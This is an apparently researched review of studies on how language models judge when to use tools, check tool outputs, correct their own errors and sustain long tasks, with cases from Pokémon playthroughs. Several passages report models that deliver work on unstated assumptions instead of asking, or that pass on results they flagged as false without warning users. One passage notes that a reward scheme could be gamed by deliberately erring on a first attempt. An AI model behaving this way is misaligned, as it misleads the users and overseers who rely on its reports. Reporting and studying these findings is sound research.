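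Qwen3-8B used the calculator needlessly on 38.2% of the arithmetic questions and failed to use it when necessary on only 3.5%. On factual questions, it searched needlessly on 13.2% and failed to search when necessary on 17.9%. This looks more like separate habits for arithmetic and facts than a general judgement of what it can do. However, the error rates partly reflect a strict definition of needing help, which counts a model as needing a tool even if it is right nine times out of ten without one.

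Training also explains differences between models of similar size. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B called a tool on 77.7% of the questions that didn't need one, while Qwen2.5-72B never did.

A trained habit can reflect a model's real weaknesses. *CoBRA* (2026), from researchers at Tencent and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes a training method that compares a model's results with and without a tool and rewards the model for choosing the better option. The method helped Qwen3-4B, a small model, use tools more efficiently and answer more accurately. A habit learned this way suits the model that learned it, but may become outdated when the model or the tool changes.

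### Whether models call tools when they need them

Let s₀(x) be a model's score on task x without a tool and s₁(x) its score with one, both between 0 and 1. The gain from the tool is

Δ(x) = s₁(x) − s₀(x)

and the model should call the tool when the gain is greater than the cost. Since no score can exceed 1, the gain can't exceed 1 − s₀(x), so a model that would answer perfectly alone has nothing to gain. Wu and colleagues distinguish a model's need for help, which depends on its unaided score, from the gain, which also depends on what the tool will return and how well the model will use it. A model could know its own limits exactly and still misjudge the gain.

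In one study, seven models described people, places and other things that had come up in real chatbot conversations. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without web search and 0.86 when it had to search every time. When it could choose, it searched 32% of the time and scored 0.85. Choosing the better option every time would have scored 0.94, but that is too optimistic as a target. GPT-5.5's answers vary between runs, so picking the better of two answers afterwards raises the score even if searching makes no difference.

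For all seven models, always searching did at least as well as letting the model decide whether to search. Search improved 44% of GPT-OSS-120B's poor or middling unaided answers, but it worsened 32% of the answers that were already good.

Studies disagree on whether models use tools too much or too little. Soni tested 19 models on 1,000 questions in fields such as medicine and law. A quarter of the questions needed no tool. All but the two Llama models called a tool needlessly at most 1.6% of the time but skipped 12% to 29% of the calls they needed. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found heavy overuse in six open models. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which models could do without tools. Soni told the models when to call a tool and when to answer directly, while Sun and colleagues' standard instructions did not, which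 probably explains some of the difference.

The kind of error may also depend on the model's strength. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) reports that more than half of the failures of GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro came from leaving out a necessary tool call. Weaker models more often chose the wrong tool or repeated a call.

Telling a model to use tools sparingly can also discourage calls it needs. When Sun and colleagues told a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that tool calls were expensive, it lost about two and a half times as much accuracy per avoided call on hard tasks as on easy ones. Asking models to think first about whether they needed a tool sometimes lowered accuracy too. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9% because it wrote that it would call a tool and then never made a valid call.

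The information a model needs to decide whether to use a tool often exists inside the network. Sun and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether each model would fail without a tool, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96. Cheng and colleagues used a probe to force or block tool calls, which reduced Qwen3-8B's wrong decisions about tool use on new arithmetic questions from 41.6% to 9.4%. They conclude that models mostly recognize when they need a tool but don't act on it. However, the probe may be detecting that a sum is long rather than that the model knows its limits. It did much worse on factual questions, where the wording is a poor guide to difficulty.

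### Whether models check what comes back

A workaround also fails if a tool returns false information and the model accepts it. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, secretly altered what tools returned to 14 models. When the false information was plausible, the models repeated it in their final answers 68.0% of the time for web search, 40.1% for summaries by another model and 35.5% for code. Even on questions they had answered correctly without search, they adopted the false result 56.4% of the time. When the errors were absurd, such as a search result that gave "11" as the name of the German chancellor, the models still accepted them 12.6% of the time.

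In a smaller test of web search, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and two other frontier models accepted about half of the plausible errors. Some models questioned a result in their written reasoning, and even stated the correct answer, but then gave the user the false one without a warning. Telling models to verify results helped with all three tools.

Soni's test rewards the opposite behaviour. Its tools return values that contradict what a model probably remembers, and a model that trusts its memory fails. A model that always believed its tools would look good to Soni and bad to Yang and colleagues. What it should do depends on how reliable each source is. Suppose the tool is right with probability t and the model with probability m, and their errors are independent. If they disagree and one of them is right, the chance that it is the tool is

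t(1 − m) / [t(1 − m) + m(1 − t)]

which is above one half only when t is greater than m. A model that is right 90% of the time should overrule a tool that is right 80% of the time, because the tool has only a 31% chance of being the correct one. If the tool is right 99% of the time, that chance is 92% and the model should give way. An overconfident model will overrule its tools too often, but Yang and colleagues' results show that models also give way when they shouldn't.

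### The Pokémon playthroughs

Public playthroughs of Pokémon games show models using workarounds over tens of thousands of steps. In these children's games, the player explores a map, collects items, solves puzzles and wins battles. For a language model, the hard parts include reading the small, blocky graphics and remembering where it has been. David Hershey of Anthropic has streamed successive Claude models playing Pokémon Red since early 2025. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, recounts where the models got stuck.

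Claude Opus 4.5 needed a key card that was lying on the floor of an office tower. It often didn't see the card, and when it did, it usually mistook the card for an unimportant character. The search took longer than the whole 29,000-step run up to that point. In the next difficult area, Opus 4.5 used its notes to search systematically and finished in about 8,000 steps. When it later had to go back for an item, the notes led it there quickly. Then, in a mansion where switches open and close barriers, it couldn't work out what each switch did, filled its notes with wrong conclusions, and took 112,000 steps to get through.

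Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road, the last cave, in about 30,000 steps and stayed there for months. The cave's puzzles require pushing boulders onto switches in the floor, and Opus 4.6 didn't recognize the switches. It solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach. This worked around its poor vision but was too slow for the later puzzles, which had many more possible positions.

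The post attributes Opus 4.6's trouble with the boulder puzzles to poor vision. A reader replied that the model could see that the switch tile looked different, but dismissed it as an item or decoration and rarely thought to find the target before moving the boulder. At one point it wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles, but it deleted the note while cleaning up its memory. If the reader is right, Opus 4.6 had already found a better workaround before it deleted the note.

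For Opus 4.7, Hershey added tools for zooming in and saving screenshots, and allowed longer sequences of button presses. He had also removed some earlier aids, including a second Claude that criticized the player's decisions. Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. It could see the switches without the zoom tool, so the weakness that had stopped Opus 4.6 had largely gone away. The saved screenshots helped a little, by letting Opus 4.7 realize that it had mistaken one building for another.

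Opus 4.7 also worked around a problem it didn't have. After struggling in a dark tunnel, it left to fetch an ability that lights up caves. The light would have helped a person, but the harness already marked the tiles where Opus 4.7 could walk.

Engineers planned many of the workarounds in other playthroughs. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Hu (2026) examined nine public harnesses and found that several gave the model its exact position from the game's memory, because models couldn't reliably tell floors from walls. A model that finishes the game this way relies on the engineers' workaround for its poor vision rather than devising its own.

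The newest models need far less of this help. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, using only screenshots, without maps or navigation aids. Hu built a harness to match that description. At each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and could press buttons or rewrite the notes. It won the first of the game's eight badges in 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. Hu ran it only once and stopped soon after that badge, so this confirms only the early part of Anthropic's result.

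Even this harness contained some of the designer's planning. It instructed the model to treat its notes as guesses and retest them. Hu added this instruction after a small model wrote that it couldn't move in any direction and relied on that note for more than 1,800 turns.

Fable 5 also had help from its training data. It named Oak's Parcel in its notes 141 turns before the game mentioned the item, although Hu had told it not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon. Knowing the route in advance makes up for a poor sense of direction, but nobody planned this as a workaround, and it works only for well-documented games. In *The Brave Wanderer*, Hu had Fable 5 play a fan-made game from January 2026 that was almost certainly missing from its training data. In 2,000 turns it made progress that would take a person 40 to 60 minutes, compared with 2.5 to 3 hours in FireRed. The new game's maps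 were also harder, so memory may not explain the whole gap.

In the unfamiliar game, Fable 5 began to draw a map in words, using its own notation for entrances and paths. The instructions suggested that it note its location but didn't mention a map. This is the closest any model came in these playthroughs to planning its own workaround, although training may well have taught it to keep notes in general. The map wasn't good enough to lead Fable 5 back to a healing centre it had walked past early on, and when a quest sent it there hours later, it couldn't find the building.

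Designers can give a model a notebook, but how much it helps depends on what the model writes in it. Anthropic reports that in Slay the Spire, a card game, keeping notes in files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* describes another single run, in which Hu removed the advice about what to write and how many buttons to press at once. Fable 5 still progressed faster than it had in FireRed, though Hu found that it knew Sapphire's walkthroughs too.

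### Weaknesses that resist substitution

A workaround is hard to find when using it requires the same weak skill. A model that gets lost can draw a map, but it has to know where it is to draw the map and to follow it. Poor judgement about when to get help is the clearest case, because the model has to recognize that its judgement is poor before it can hand the decision to someone else.

A fixed rule can sometimes replace this judgement. In Wu and colleagues' test, always searching worked at least as well as letting the models choose, and a harness could enforce that rule. But someone has to know which tool is relevant, and if the help comes from a person, always asking takes up so much of their time that they might as well do the work themselves.

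Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents ask a person for help at the right time. They took 300 programming and database tasks and removed three to five essential details from each or made them unclear, such as how short a "quick" pit stop has to be. The agent could ask about any of these details, and a program standing in for the person answered only if the question was specific enough. Most of these problems became apparent only after the agent had started work.

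Four frontier models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when given all the details, but 5% to 39% when they had to ask for missing ones. On the programming tasks, their success rate fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. The models usually filled the gaps with assumptions and delivered the work, although they could have asked or declined to continue.

These success rates understate how well the models asked for missing details, because one unresolved gap was enough to fail a task. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. At that rate, if the gaps are independent, it would resolve every gap in a four-gap task in only 14% of attempts (0.61⁴).

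Training can improve this judgement. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking relevant questions that filled the gaps, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between database and programming tasks. This makes it less likely that the model learned only a narrow habit, though both kinds of task involve code and the same way of asking. Frontier models have also improved. Scale Labs, which runs the benchmark, now lists scores of 79.67 for Muse Wonder 1.0 and 65.32 for GPT-6 Astra. Both are higher than any score the April models got when they had to ask, whether for tasks solved, gaps filled or relevance of the questions.

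## How models find and correct their own mistakes

An agent that didn't foresee a failure, or chose a workaround that didn't work, can still recover, but it has to notice that something is wrong, find the mistake, and correct it. An agent can manage one of these steps and fail at the next. The Gemini agent that sold merchandise online noticed that its clicks had no effect, but blamed the website instead of its own inaccurate clicking. A coding agent may find the faulty line in a program and then replace it with another faulty line.

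Outside feedback can detect a model's mistakes for it. When a coding agent runs its tests and one fails, it no longer has to judge whether the program is right. An error message that names a line also helps locate the mistake, although programs often crash on a different line from the one that needs fixing. The model still has to work out the repair.

Without feedback, a model has to check its own work, and for some tasks checking is much easier than solving. In the number game Countdown, players add, subtract, multiply and divide given numbers to reach a target. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reaching 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. One solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4, which takes three operations to check. Finding it is harder because there are 7,680 ways to write an expression that uses each number once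 (24 orders, 64 choices of operations and 5 ways to place the brackets).

A model has no shortcut for checking its reading of a photographed clock. To check by eye, it has to read the clock again, with the same weakness. Many word problems are similar, since the only way to check an answer may be to repeat the reasoning, and a model that misunderstood the question once may well misunderstand it again.

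### Reviewing an answer without feedback

Several papers from 2023 reported that models gave much better answers after reviewing their own work. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of the most impressive gains depended on oracle labels, which tell the system whether an answer matches the answer key. The earlier researchers used these labels to stop the review as soon as the model got the right answer.

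Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with and without labels. A model answered a question, looked for problems in its answer, and answered again, for up to two rounds. The tests included grade-school word problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice common-sense questions (CommonSenseQA).

| Model and test | First answer | After review with labels | After two rounds without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
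| GPT-3.5, word problems | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, word problems | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The labels reveal every mistake and prevent the model from changing a right answer, so accuracy can't fall. They help even more on multiple-choice questions. Each CommonSenseQA question has five options, and GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the questions wrong at first. Two random guesses among the other four options would fix half of those mistakes and raise its accuracy to 87.9%. It reached 89.7% with labels, so most of the gain required no ability to find or understand a mistake.

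Without labels, the models changed many answers that had been right. In one problem, a man eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts cost $5, and the model has to work out how much he spends in 30 days. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75, but when told to find problems with its answer, it reported a mistake that wasn't there. That instruction implies that a problem exists, but a more neutral one, which said that the answer could be correct or incorrect, didn't help either. With it, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on the word problems fell from 91.5% to 90.0%. That is a difference of only three answers in a sample of 200 questions, so the safest conclusion is that the review did nothing useful.

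Huang and colleagues found two other ways in which earlier studies had made correction look better than it was. One was to ignore how many responses each method used. When several copies of a model debated the word problems, they got 83.0% right after producing nine responses per question, while a majority vote among nine independent responses got 88.2%. The other was to leave part of the task out of the original instructions. In one study, a model had to write text using 20 to 30 given words, and review raised its coverage of those words from 44% to 67%. The first prompt hadn't clearly said that it must use all of them. When Huang and colleagues added that instruction, the first attempt covered 81.8% of the words, and the same review lowered coverage to 75.1%.

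They concluded that the main difficulty was detection, since the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was correct. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) cites other researchers who found that the best models of the time couldn't reliably find mistakes even in simple, unambiguous cases. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a survey by Kamoi and others found no convincing case of models correcting themselves through prompting alone, except on tasks exceptionally well suited to it.

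Outside feedback helps only if it contains information about the mistake. Huang and colleagues point to work in which models repaired programs much better after seeing what happened when the programs ran. A user's doubt may not contain such information, and *Are You Sure?* (2023) reports that models became less accurate when a user challenged their answers. Feedback can also have too little detail to guide a repair. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which strong models saw a program's test cases but not the desired outcomes, and failed to correct their mistakes.

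### Training a model to correct itself

Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to train a model to correct its own mistakes. Before the training, they gave Gemini 1.5 Flash problems from MATH, a set of competition-style math questions, and then told it that there might be an error in its solution. Its accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second, because it corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of the problems but changed right answers to wrong ones on 15.8%.

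After a model was trained to imitate cases in which it had changed a wrong answer to a right one, its accuracy still fell by 14.2 points between its first and second attempts. Every example began with a wrong answer, so the model had no examples of leaving a right answer alone. Adding cases in which a right answer stayed right removed the drop, but the second attempt was then only 0.4 points more accurate than the first.

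Another problem with imitation was that the examples contained the original model's mistakes, but training changed which mistakes the model made. In one version, the model got steadily better at correcting a fixed collection of old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones.

Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model practises on its own latest attempts. But it also allows a shortcut, in which the model learns to give the best answer it can at first and then repeat it. Kumar and colleagues designed a method called SCoRe to discourage this. In its first stage, training rewards only the second answer and keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. Improvement then has to come from the second attempt. In the next stage, each answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the second attempt also earns a bonus of

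α(r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two answers and α is a positive number. If α is 2, for example, fixing a wrong answer earns 3 in total, giving the right answer twice earns 2, and spoiling a right answer costs 1. With these numbers, a model could earn the most by deliberately getting the first answer wrong. Gemini evidently didn't learn to do that, because its accuracy on the first attempt rose to 60.0%.

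The model reached 64.4% accuracy on its second attempt. Kumar and colleagues describe this as a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, because a second attempt now raised accuracy by 4.4 points, whereas it had previously lowered it by 11.2. Most of the improvement came from leaving right answers alone. The share of problems that went from right to wrong fell by 14.4 points, to 1.4%, while the share that went from wrong to right rose by only 1.2 points, to 5.8%. The model had fewer wrong first answers to fix than before, but it still fixed only about one in seven.

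Training improved self-correction more in programming. On HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, Gemini 1.0 Pro improved from 52.4% to 64.6% between attempts after training, without seeing any test results. It fixed 15.2% of the tasks, compared with 7.9% before training. Newer methods, such as one in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), are still compared with SCoRe.

### Backtracking in reasoning models

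A model that writes out its reasoning can also correct itself before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Nobody showed it how to check its work. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers became much longer.

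During R1-Zero's training, words associated with checking, such as "verify" and "wrong", became five to seven times as frequent. In one solution, the model squared both sides of an equation, did some algebra, then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and started again from the original equation. DeepSeek calls this an "aha moment". The word "wait" was almost absent early in training and became much more common after about step 8,000. But DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of the model's answers at step 8,200, so the higher limit may account for some of the increase.

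Training doesn't produce these habits equally in every model. Gandhi and colleagues gave two small models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both started out poor at it, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama only 30%. The researchers looked for four habits in the models' reasoning:

- verification, or checking a result
- backtracking, or giving up an approach that isn't working
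- setting subgoals
- working backwards from the target

Qwen already used all four habits more often than Llama before training. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour only if the model sometimes tries it and succeeds, so Llama had little to strengthen. Gandhi and colleagues then trained Llama on a few examples of the habits before reinforcement learning. When the examples included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen. Training on filler text of the same length made no difference, so longer responses alone weren't enough.

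Examples with wrong answers worked as well as examples with right ones, as long as they showed the habits. Llama therefore seems to have learned a way of searching from the examples, and the rewards then taught it to search successfully. This gives some support to the idea that trial and error can make up for weaknesses, because a model may not need correct solutions to learn how to recover. But every attempt in the game Countdown is easy to check, and the experiment doesn't show that the habits help where checking is hard.

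All this checking can also achieve less than it seems to. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) analysed the reasoning of eight models, including a version of DeepSeek-R1, on five sets of mathematics problems. The models often kept reflecting on an answer after reaching it, but over 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up between 17% and 48% of the text and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

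Kang and colleagues then trained two other models on reasoning that contained different amounts of reflection. The models trained on the most reflection scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the least. Nearly all of the gain came from getting the first answer right more often, and only 0.3 points came from correcting a wrong first answer.

Backtracking may still be useful, because the researchers counted only what happened after a model first reached an answer. A model that abandons a bad line of algebra halfway through has corrected itself, but in this analysis the benefit shows up only as a more accurate first answer. Together, the studies suggest that reasoning models do most of their useful correcting before they reach an answer and mostly confirm it afterwards.

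### The blind spot for a model's own errors

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separated these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one condition, the user asked what 1 + 1 is and suggested the answer 3. In the other, the user only asked the question, and Tsui started the model's reply with "The answer is 3" and let the model continue. A model that corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply has the necessary knowledge.

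Tsui measures the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

A model that corrects 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own would have a blind spot of 65%, because its correction rate is 65% lower for its own errors. The average blind spot across 14 open models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%. The errors ranged from trivial ones to flawed steps in longer mathematical solutions. Among commercial models, the blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

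Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some corrected their own errors more often than the user's. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. In typical collections of example conversations, more than half the replies contain no words like "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two large collections of text from reasoning models, the median example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples of this kind reduced its blind spot by 76%, even though the test was mostly mathematics and few of the examples were.

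Adding the word "Wait" after the error was even simpler, and it reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average without any training. When the error was in its own reply, Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off reached the right answer 4.5% of the time without "Wait" and 79.3% of the time with it. The model could evidently find and correct most of these errors when prompted to check.

However, every reply in the test contained an error, so "Wait" never followed a right answer. The test therefore can't measure how often the word would make a model abandon one, which was the main problem when Huang and colleagues asked models to review their work. Tsui had also inserted the errors, so they weren't really the models' own. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Many real mistakes probably persist because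 the model lacks the knowledge to recognize them, in which case presenting them as someone else's won't help much.

Tsui also compared the internal activity of two small models when the error came from the user and when it came from the model. The activity differed consistently, and shifting it towards the pattern for a user's error made the models correct more of their own errors. "Wait" hardly changed that pattern, so it seems to work in another way.

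If the blind spot depends on who appears to have made the error, a harness could get around it by showing a model its own work as if someone else had written it. *Cross-Context Review* proposes a version of this in which the model reviews its output in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced it. The proposal is plausible, but the paper didn't measure the blind spot directly. A fresh session also gives the reviewer no new facts, and the reviewer in Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' planning experiment was little help without them.

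### Finding another route when a tool fails

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, August 2025) presents a test in which the environment both detects and locates errors. The test gives an agent 830 questions about databases and a library of 4,450 lookup functions. The agent searches the library, reads the descriptions of the functions it finds, and writes code to call them. It can answer each question in at least two ways that share no functions. One way uses a single function, while another may combine two or more.

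In the difficult condition, the system disables the first suitable function the agent tries to use. The agent then gets a message that the function is unavailable and that it should try a different one. The agent hasn't made a mistake and doesn't have to work out what went wrong. It only has to find the other route, which always exists.

| Model | Correct with all functions working | Correct after a function fails |
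|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |

With a function disabled, every model lost more than a third of its correct answers. Larger models within the same family answered more questions correctly, but they also did worse when a function was disabled.

The agents' main difficulty was finding the right tools. In 53% to 66% of the failed attempts, depending on the model, the necessary functions never appeared in the agent's search results. In another 12% to 26%, they appeared but the agent didn't use them. When Wang and colleagues removed the search and showed Qwen 2.5 only the three functions relevant to each question, disabling a function lowered its accuracy only slightly. The model could switch to an alternative it was shown, but had trouble finding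 one among thousands. Some of the drop in accuracy with search may come from a harder search, because a question's wording may lead more naturally to the single function that answers it than to the several functions needed to replace it.

Successful attempts took fewer turns than unsuccessful ones, so persistence helped less than you might expect. When the researchers removed every function that could solve the task, Llama 3.3 often gave up before its budget ran out, while Qwen 2.5 usually kept trying. An agent that can't recognize an unsolvable task will use up its whole budget on it, but if it gives up easily, it will miss solutions that exist.

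The test provides little evidence about the agents of late 2026. Wang and colleagues left out the latest commercial models of the time because of cost, and ran only preliminary experiments with reasoning models. All five models in the table lack the training in backtracking that nearly removed the blind spot Tsui found. The Pokémon runs are newer but less controlled evidence that models can recover from a wrong idea, though sometimes very slowly.

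### Evidence of error that doesn't change the answer

A model may detect a problem and still continue as before. Some models in the car-wash test, and some that received false search results, wrote down the evidence of a mistake but did not use it in their answers.

In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) discusses epistemic akrasia, in which an agent believes something while judging that the belief is unjustified. Agolli argues that two contradictory outputs aren't enough to establish it, because a model may be responding to two different prompts. The agent has to rely on the belief in its further reasoning and actions, while its negative judgment affects what it reports or checks.

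Agolli argues that giving up the belief can make such an agent worse at telling good reasoning from bad, even though it seems the obvious thing to do. His example is a set of 1,000 conclusions, each of which a reliable reviewer has warned against. The warning is right in 900 cases and wrong in 100. An agent gains one point for keeping a well-founded conclusion and loses one for keeping an ill-founded one. It scores 0 if it gives up every conclusion and −800 if it keeps them all.

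Now suppose the agent has an internal signal, such as a degree of confidence, that is present for 95% of the well-founded conclusions and 5% of the ill-founded ones. The part of the agent that judges its reasoning has no access to this signal. If the agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, it keeps 95 good ones and 45 bad ones and scores 50. It does better than an agent that obeys every warning, although it often keeps conclusions that its own judgment rejects.

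The self-assessment can be very accurate overall but still a bad guide in these cases. Agolli gives the self-assessment some information of its own, so that it judges 920 of the 1,000 conclusions correctly. But it rejects 101 of the 140 conclusions that the agent keeps, and 57 of those 101 are well-founded. Forcing the agent to give up all 101 would lower its score from 50 to 37.

The result depends on a very good signal. If the signal were present for more than about 10.6% of the ill-founded conclusions, instead of 5%, the agent would do better to obey every warning. Agolli says that nobody has shown that a current system works this way. The best evidence is indirect, because it concerns whether answers are correct rather than whether the reasoning behind them is sound. In one study that Agolli cites, a probe that read a model's internal state distinguished right answers from wrong ones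 better than the model's own judgment did (AUROC 0.85 against 0.74). Another found that a model's internal confidence predicted whether it would change its answer after contrary advice.

An agent can also keep a conclusion that it should drop. Agolli describes an auditing agent that sees two entries with the same identifier and concludes that a company has paid an invoice twice, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. When the agent assesses its own work, it correctly finds the conclusion unsupported, but keeps it anyway. The disagreement looks the same as in the other example, so a rule that always favours the original conclusion, or always favours the self-assessment, will be wrong in one of them. Rewarding agreement during training has the same flaw, because a model can learn to agree with itself by approving whatever it has already concluded.

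Agolli's alternative is to let a negative judgment trigger a check without forcing a retraction. Suppose the agent has to decide which of the 101 disputed conclusions to report. It gains one point for each correct report and loses one for each wrong report, and it can check any conclusion reliably but loses 0.2 points each time. Withdrawing all the conclusions scores 0, and reporting them all scores 13. Checking them all first scores 36.8, because the agent reports only the 57 correct ones and loses 20.2 points for the checks. The check has to do more than repeat the method that produced the conclusion.

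## How errors and repairs add up over a long task

A long task gives a model many chances to go wrong. In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, took part in a debate in New York with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model produces text one piece at a time, basing each piece on those before it.) LeCun's reasoning was that if each step has a probability e of going wrong, and the model never recovers from a mistake, its chance of completing n steps correctly is

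(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per step, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step task succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. Even small errors would make any long enough task fail, however good the plan.

Now suppose that the model notices and fixes a share r of its errors. Only the rest do lasting damage, so the chance of success becomes

(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

If the model repairs nine errors in ten, the 100-step task succeeds about 90% of the time. The success rate still falls as tasks get longer, to 37% at 1,000 steps. These repairs therefore let the model do tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

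This formula assumes that errors are independent, that repairs cost nothing, and that checking never turns a right step into a wrong one. The last assumption often fails when a model reviews its own work, as with Gemini before Kumar and colleagues trained it. If checking spoils a share f of right steps, the chance of failure at each step is

e(1 − r) + (1 − e)f

With the numbers above, a check that spoils one right step in 110 cancels the whole benefit of repairing nine errors in ten.

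The amount of repair work depends on when errors are detected. If the model detects each mistake immediately, redoing the faulty steps adds only about 1% to the work. If it detects a failure only at the end and has to start again, the 100-step task takes 2.7 attempts on average, and the 1,000-step task becomes impractical.

Independence is the assumption that researchers have tested most directly, and it fails for some models.

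### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated planning from execution, which is carrying out the steps of a plan. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 40 and "chair" is −15, the total after those two words is 25. The model didn't have to plan or recall anything from training.

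All but the two smallest models, which had 4 billion parameters each, did the first step almost perfectly. But within 15 turns, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having gotten every total right. Larger models kept their totals correct for much longer than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

Sinha and colleagues also turned LeCun's formula around. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with a success rate of s is

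H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance at about 693 steps. This gain of less than one percentage point would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it lets the model do tasks ten times as long.

The formula assumes constant accuracy, but the models got worse as they went on. Adding 20 to a wrong total is no harder than adding 20 to a right one, so harder arithmetic can't explain the decline. The cause could have been the growing length of the text or the mistakes in it. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

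Length alone lowered accuracy, which was below its starting level at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was right. Adding errors to the history lowered it further, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. This is probably because the models learned to continue text in the same pattern, and a history full of mistakes makes another mistake a plausible continuation. Very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history but still got worse when it contained errors.

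The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering, which were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers, and the setup removed the reasoning from previous turns, so each turn was nearly a fresh start. Their training may also have helped, because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead of continuing the text. For models without reasoning, deleting the earlier turns reduced the problem, but telling them to verify their answers didn't fully solve it.

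Deleting the history may lead an agent to retry a route that has already failed. A harness could keep a short note of the failure and drop the rest, but a person or the model would have to decide what to write in the note.

Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. When Sinha and colleagues supplied many words at once and asked only for the total, even the largest models without written reasoning failed beyond six words. Among reasoning models, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would be making about one uncorrected error in 9,800 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540.

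Adding numbers is an unusually simple task to execute, and a model can do it in any order, so these figures don't carry over to other work. But Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of agents, including a simulated household and an online shop. Their results change how to read failures on long puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi in Apple's tests. If a model follows the right method for many moves and then makes a mistake, the problem is execution, and a better plan wouldn't help.

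### A constant rate of failure

METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. It gives an agent many tasks, most of them in software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it then fits a curve to the agent's success rate against task length. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50%.

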